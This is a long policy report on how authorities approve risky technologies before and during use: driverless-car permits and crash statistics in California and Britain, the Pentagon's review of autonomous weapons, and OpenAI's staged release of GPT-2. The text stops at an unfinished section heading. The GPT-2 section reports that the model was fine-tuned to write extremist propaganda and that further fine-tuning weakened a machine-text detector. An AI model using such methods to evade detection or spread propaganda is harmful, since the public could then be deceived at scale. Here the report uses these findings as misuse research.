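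Cities have little say in whether driverless cars get permits. When Waymo sought to expand into more of California in January 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments should have a say in the decision. CPUC staff replied that their task was only to check the passenger safety plan, that road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and that the other points were policy questions for a separate proceeding. They asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions and keeping out unaccompanied children. They approved the expansion in August, almost nine months after the DMV had. The commission had approved two earlier expansions in less than two months each.

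### Why test miles cannot establish a death rate

Fatal crashes are so rare that no practical amount of test driving can measure how often they happen. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to do so, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose that deaths occur independently, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). If a fleet's true rate is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, this probability falls to 5 percent when

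n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet with a higher death rate than human drivers would have less than a 5 percent chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. Covering that distance without a death would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do it. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

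Measuring the rate is harder still. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

California's 50,000-mile minimum is tiny by comparison. A fleet a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 95 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone. The minimum can expose only frequent faults, such as cars that often stop in traffic. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that California is the only state to require a set number of miles, despite the statistical research.

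Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive these distances before release. Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* reports their warning that it may be impossible to establish the cars' reliability with certainty before the public uses them. Only a large fleet can cover hundreds of millions of miles in a few years, and a company can hardly pay for one without passengers. Developers therefore have to do some of the learning while the public uses the cars, and permits can keep the early fleets small during that period.

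The calculation treats the software as fixed, although companies update it often, and leaves out everything except miles driven. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, accepts the calculation as a check on overconfident claims but prefers to ask how much driving adds to the confidence developers already have from their precautions. Good evidence from simulation, test tracks and design reviews would reduce the miles needed, but a regulator would then have to judge how far to trust that evidence, most of which comes from the company.

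In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In most of their scenarios the earlier release saved more lives, because human drivers kept causing fatal crashes during the wait. The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer, which test driving cannot establish.

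### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors, held every permit it needed. It received approval for a driverless passenger service on 2 June 2022, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. In August 2023 the commission let both Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

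On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman at a junction on Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull out of traffic. It drove on about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

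By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged her, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff met state and federal officials that day, planning to play them the full video without explaining it. The law firm found that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted the video, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the car's first stop. It learned of the rest from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to journalists and its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety.

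On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's permission, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

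Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. These were small sums for General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

Test driving would probably not have revealed the fault, since even 10 million miles is 200 times the distance California now requires at each stage. But someone reviewing a safety case could have foreseen, without crash statistics, that a person might be under the car after a collision, and asked how the car would check before it moved. For faults like this one, the safety case required by the 2026 rules is probably more useful than the mileage minimum.

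The permits let the state take the cars off the road within a day of deciding to act. The state took three weeks to decide, partly because the best evidence was in the company's recordings.

### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo kept its permits and grew. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

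By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

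Waymo counted its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for ordinary streets, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusted these figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some districts have more crashes than others.

It also raised the injury crash figure for human drivers, because about 32 percent of these crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

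The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Driverless-car companies have to report even slight contacts, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether an ordinary person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes definitely or possibly met that test, according to the study's abstract, *Rise of the machines*. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

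The result varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two studies counted different crashes, which affects the size of the advantage, so both figures can be right.

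Raw crash totals are misleading while a fleet is growing. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers is strong for the streets where they operate, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In one of these, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo. At the national rate for human drivers, one would expect only about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so the result depends on whether one counts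 every death or only those that the driverless car caused. Waymo partly avoids this problem in its table by combining deaths with serious injuries, which are more common.

Waymo would need a much larger fleet to settle the matter within a decade. Quartz (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles in March, so the cars drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. At that pace they would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion, and a fleet five times as large would take about nine. By then the company will have changed its software many times. Analysts cited by Quartz also noted that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record is a poor guide to how they would do elsewhere.

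### One fault in thousands of cars

Unlike human drivers, whose mistakes vary, cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, as Waymo's did around school buses. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 someone filmed a Waymo car driving around such a bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, more than 800 miles away, counted at least 19 similar violations that autumn.

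In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The company had already sent a correction over the internet in November, so nobody had to take a car to a garage. A city would have had to warn or fine human drivers one at a time, and correcting one would not have changed how the others drove.

A company can send a software fix to every car at once, but the fix may not work. Austin's schools reported more violations after the update, and again after the recall, and in January 2026 federal accident investigators opened an inquiry. Waymo's software changes had not fully corrected the cars' behaviour, so someone outside the company still had to monitor how they drove around school buses. A later recall, over cars that drove into construction zones, covered almost the entire fleet. Waymo stopped using highways while it worked on the problem, according to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for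 Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*.

Shared software can also make many cars fail at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars asked at the same time that the answers came late, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. A test with a few cars would not have revealed this problem, because the queue formed only when there were hundreds of cars. San Diego's transit agency cited the incident in its objection the following year.

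Such failures also undermine the statistics, which assume that crashes happen independently. A good record over 271 million miles is weak evidence that the next software update will be safe, because an update could put a new fault into thousands of cars overnight. Companies can reduce this danger by sending each update to a few cars first, much as California makes them start with a small test fleet.

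### Tesla's release to car owners

Tesla put its driving software into far more cars without going through California's permit steps. The state's definition of an autonomous vehicle leaves out any system that needs a person to control or monitor it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the company now labels "Supervised", can steer, brake and turn through city streets, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over.

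Tesla released the software in stages of its own choosing. It gave a test version to a small group of customers in October 2020, extended it the next year to owners with high safety scores based on their driving data, and in November 2022 offered it to everyone in North America who had paid for it. In February 2023, when Waymo had only several hundred cars, Tesla recalled the software in about 363,000 cars after NHTSA found that they might roll through stop signs or go straight from a turning lane.

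The owner of such a car does much the same job as the safety driver in California's first step, but without the training the state requires for test drivers. Even trained people find it hard to keep watching a system that usually works. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

Tesla's approach has two advantages. A person can correct many of the software's mistakes before they do harm, and a large fleet encounters rare situations sooner than a small one. But the crash rate of a supervised car depends on both the software and the person, so it does not show how often the software would have crashed alone. A regulator would need to know that before allowing the driver's seat to be empty.

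The legal difference also applies to taxis. In August 2026, Tesla ran a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat, using the type of permit that a limousine company holds, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla therefore did not have to file the safety reports that Waymo does. The rule makes some sense because a human driver is still responsible, but it leaves the public with less information about a system that hundreds of thousands of people use.

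Federal law does not fill this gap, because the United States does not approve car models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls afterwards. In May 2026, Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would also prevent states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system once its maker had prepared a safety case.

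### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain chose a national system. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

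The Act also addresses problems that arose with Cruise and Tesla. A company is responsible for how its authorised car drives, so a person who has properly handed over control is not guilty of an offence if the car runs a red light. It is a crime to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think it drives itself. It is also a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and the maximum sentence for this is 14 years in prison if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. Services that resemble taxis need the consent of the local licensing authority, which is the kind of say San Diego's officials wanted.

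In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. British officials will face the same shortage of evidence about deaths as Californian ones. The Act partly allows for this by requiring ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform on the road and publish a report each year. It also lets inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame, and lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

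## Autonomous weapons and approval before development and before use

A defence ministry usually orders a weapon, judges whether it is ready and uses it, without the outside permits that a carmaker needs in California. The United States nevertheless requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Most states have also promised by treaty to check that their new weapons are lawful. Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has shown that there may be little time for such checks.

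### The Pentagon's two approvals

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on one chosen tank is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find and hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

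Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of two points:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
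| Human control | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Demonstrations have confirmed this, and operators have adequate training and clear ways to switch functions on and off |
| Limits | The design keeps attacks within the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator, and takes account of risks to non-targets | Someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
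| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | The tests are done, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Formal development begins only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and reviewed a preliminary design, so a prototype may well exist by then. "Fielding" means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for real operations, so a commander cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon used in combat an experiment.

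The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. It also requires only that the risk of hitting the wrong target be acceptable while the weapon remains effective, not that the risk be as low as possible. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without placing major new limits on development.

### Exemptions and an untested process

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. So are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

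The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one US Navy, killing three airmen. The Patriot system worked largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust it.

No part of the Pentagon triggered the full review in the directive's first decade. Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, confirmed this in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the revision, officials declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The prospect of a review may have discouraged the armed services from proposing risky weapons,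 or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted. Without records of what officials approved or refused, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

### Whether the 2023 rules still apply

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the military's use of AI while competitors moved ahead. It also calls for rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 rules.

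A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to close its bases to US forces.

Human control was already in dispute. Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgment. A defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the 2023 directive. The directive's text does not support that description, since it sets out how officials may approve weapons that choose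 their own targets.

Congress could make the rules harder to change by putting them in a statute, which a secretary of defence cannot rewrite as he or she can a directive. In June a Senate committee approved a defence bill with its own framework for autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill emphasises human judgment but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

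### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, applies earlier in a weapon's life and to far more countries. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it has had its own policy of legal review since the 1970s, and the directive requires such a review for autonomous weapons.

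An Article 36 reviewer asks whether an army could lawfully use the weapon, for example whether the weapon can be directed at military targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The reviewer considers reliability only as far as it affects legality. The American officials must also consider training, controls, cybersecurity and monitoring after the weapon is fielded.

Few states seem to do these reviews. Studies in the 2010s commonly found that fewer than 20 were known to have a regular procedure. Others may review weapons in secret. Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings or even report that it has done a review, and no international body checks the reviews.

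A weapon that chooses its own targets is also harder to review than a rifle. Whether an attack is lawful depends on who is nearby and what the attacker expects to gain, and a reviewer cannot know either in advance. Reviewers can therefore approve a weapon for certain conditions, such as use against warships far from civilian shipping, but commanders still have to keep to those conditions.

### How the war in Ukraine shortened the interval

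Ukraine went from improvised drones to mass production in about two years. Its most common attack drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video goggles. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones in 2024. In March 2025 the defence ministry said it had bought more than 1.5 million pilot-steered drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

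The need for factories and trained specialists was a much smaller obstacle for the drones than it is for aircraft or missiles. Small workshops could assemble them from commercial motors, cameras and circuit boards, many of them made in China. The Ukrainian government simplified its approval procedures, and soldiers told manufacturers directly what had failed, so a new version could reach the front within weeks. In 2025 a Ukrainian state programme began inviting foreign companies to test their weapons in the war.

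The pressure for autonomy came largely from jamming, which cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. The usual remedy is for a pilot to mark a target on the screen and for software to steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. She found that most fighting still relied on human pilots and that full autonomy was not yet in regular use.

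Under the American definitions these drones are semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. But Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer with an Nvidia chip. Russian forces had been using it since early that year.

Armies can keep drones under human control despite jamming. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed by radio. The fibre limits range and can snag, but it shows that engineers can sometimes solve a military problem without handing the choice of target to software.

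### Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

American attempts to build drones in large numbers have gone more slowly. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or too slow to make in quantity, and that officials struggled to find software that could control drones from different companies. Those problems would have slowed the programme even without a safety review. One of its first purchases, the Switchblade 600, is a flying munition whose operator chooses the target, so it fits the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons.

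On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a larger reorganisation, a planned Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. Under a memo of 30 November, the command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon planned to nominate a commander by 7 January. Each of the armed services will also set up its own part of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

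A new unified command needs authorisation from Congress. If legislation does not come, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up its approval of weapons that shoot down drones, a process that Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes as historically lengthy. Faster buying leaves reviewers less time, though it need not weaken testing. The officials who approve a weapon also work for the secretary who wants it quickly.

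### Numbers, updates and commercial parts

The senior review examines a type of weapon, and the number of copies does not by itself require another. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target once in every 10,000 uses. An army that uses 100 of them will probably never see the error, but one that uses a million should expect about 100 wrong attacks. The formula that RAND researchers applied to fatal car crashes gives the amount of testing needed to rule out a higher error rate with 95 percent confidence:

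n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000 uses without an error.

Engineers can run many of these tests in simulation or without explosives. The errors may not be independent, though, as with cars that share software, because an enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it against every copy. The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests against adversaries who adapt, and it also requires testers to look for unexpected behaviour. But it does not limit how many copies commanders may use at first, so it lacks a staged rollout that would reveal such problems while few copies were in use.

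Engineers must test software updates to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This is a reasonable compromise, since three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not review every update in a war where jamming changes from week to week. But it relies heavily on the military service that owns the weapon to recognise when a series of small changes has added up to one that needs a new review.

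A software update can also move a weapon out of an exempt category. The same drone might carry software that follows a tank its pilot has marked, or software that picks out tanks by itself. Commanders need approval to make that change, but nobody could see the change by looking at the drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the whole chain of software that finds and selects targets as a separate weapon system. Reviewers could then examine that software once for all the drones that carry it, though they would still need to test how it works with each drone's cameras and explosives.

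The directive binds only the Pentagon. Article 36 applies more widely, because a state that arms a civilian drone has acquired a new weapon and should review it. Neither applies to an armed group that buys motors online and downloads flight software, and the parts are already on sale around the world. Export controls and limits on explosives may still slow such a group.

Companies that supply the AI can try to set limits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to support fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded on 27 February 2026 by directing that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk, as Human Rights Watch reported, and soon signed an agreement with its competitor OpenAI. The June presidential order goes further and tells agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or substantially alter an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval.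 Soldiers do need equipment that a company cannot switch off in battle. But under the order, a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault cannot simply correct it, as Waymo did with its cars, without first persuading the government.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that has 128 parties and restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules. They could not agree to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Experts have two years to prepare a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026).

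More than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Russia still objected after an all-night session, and because the convention works by consensus, the majority had to accept a weaker mandate. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

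China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might change little. Among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off, and few armies would want one like that.

### Banning weapons or regulating their use

Supporters of a ban argue that software should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it becomes. Many also doubt that it can recognise a soldier who is surrendering or wounded, and they point out that nobody may be clearly responsible when it makes a mistake. Another concern is scale, because a commander who wants to kill thousands of people now needs many soldiers, some of whom may refuse, but would need far fewer with weapons that find their own targets.

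States have banned a weapon before any army had used it widely. In 1995 they prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently. But armies had other ways to fight and could give up those lasers without losing much. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a less encouraging precedent, since five countries that border Russia withdrew from it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Those who prefer regulation to a ban note that navies have relied on automatic missile defences for decades, and that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. They also argue that precise weapons could spare civilians, and that a ban would bind only the states willing to obey it. A ban also needs a clearer definition of what it covers than a general duty of care does, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons"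 means.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed combining bans with restrictions on use. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and require human supervision. Most missile defences would remain legal. Unlike the Pentagon's review of each weapon type, the proposal would also limit the scale of use.

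Enforcement would be difficult under any of these approaches. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look the same may differ in whether their software waits for a person to choose the target. To check compliance, inspectors would need access to the software or to records of individual attacks, and armies at war have strong reasons to keep both secret.

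## GPT-2, open models and release that cannot be undone

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Training one produces a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An army that copies drone software still has to build the drones, but a trained language model needs no factory. In 2019 OpenAI tried to delay the release of a model it had already built by withholding the file.

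### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening in the same style for several paragraphs, though it sometimes repeated itself or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not release the trained model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data and training code.

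OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. It hoped that few would do so at first, and that the delay would give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the release, describe a staged process that began in February. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI adopted this approach only in May, after first withholding the model. The versions came out as follows:

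| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Text samples from all four sizes, and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A first report on misuse, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final report and a better detector |

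Four outside groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public could use them. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. Teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and detection.

### What researchers learned between the steps

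In the first Cornell study, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article. They generated 20 versions with each model size and chose the three or four most readable. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), 125 people read each text in the first stage. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66 percent of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75 percent of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. In another comparison, which OpenAI cited in August, 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real ones.

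A person had picked the best samples, so these results apply to propaganda selected by a person, not to fully automated propaganda. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study with automatic filtering. The three models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of ten for credibility. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

OpenAI said the small gain from the last step made it more inclined to release the full model. A developer who reasons this way compares each model only with the one before it, and so could approve a long series of small increases without ever judging the total.

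Detection got harder as the models grew. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words identified text from the smallest model with 88 percent accuracy, but managed only 74 percent for the largest. OpenAI's better detector reached about 95 percent. The company thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that 1 percent of a million posts come from a machine, and that the detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of text:

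- It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts.
- It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones.
- Only about 16 percent of the flagged posts are therefore machine-written.

At 99.9 percent accuracy, the share would be about 91 percent. People who want to avoid detection can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text they choose. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76 percent.

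The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism. OpenAI monitored public forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. It saw some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code and no actual misuse, and most of those discussing it seemed to lack the skill. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not observe capable groups such as state agencies. OpenAI also did this monitoring before the public had the full model, so it was better evidence about the smaller versions.

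### Two students rebuild the model

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 in August 2019, soon after OpenAI's third release. They had no previous experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research team, and followed OpenAI's description of its data to collect web pages. On most test datasets, their model predicted text about as well as the original.

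They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. In OpenAI's later tests, a detector built on a different kind of model worked better than one built on GPT-2, which gave some reason to doubt the second argument.

OpenAI's withholding therefore worked for about six months, although the company waited nine to release the model. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. Most kept their versions private, and Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, dropped a plan to publish after talking with other researchers. But a single group can end the secrecy by publishing. If five groups decide independently and each has a 20 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

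Training costs also fall over time. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch took 90 minutes and $20, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Even in 2019, the full model was unusually easy to copy because OpenAI had published its method and a university project could get the computing power. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now cost far more to train, and their developers reveal much less about their methods.

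### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers saw the secrecy as a way to attract attention. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate publicity. In a tweet collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing its work.

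The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to start considering misuse before they released a model. The critics seem to have been right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Whether OpenAI wanted publicity is harder to judge, since it got some but also published evidence that weakened its original warning.

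In November, OpenAI said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It presented the release as a test case for developers of more powerful models. It also conceded in its report that withholding the full model could no longer keep the capability secret, since others could build on the published description and the smaller versions.

Jack Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, was more critical in an essay quoted by Willison (2024). Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because people are bad at predicting how severe the effects will be. He added that governments seldom give back powers they have gained. He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments systematically monitor AI's effects on society.

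### Access through an online service

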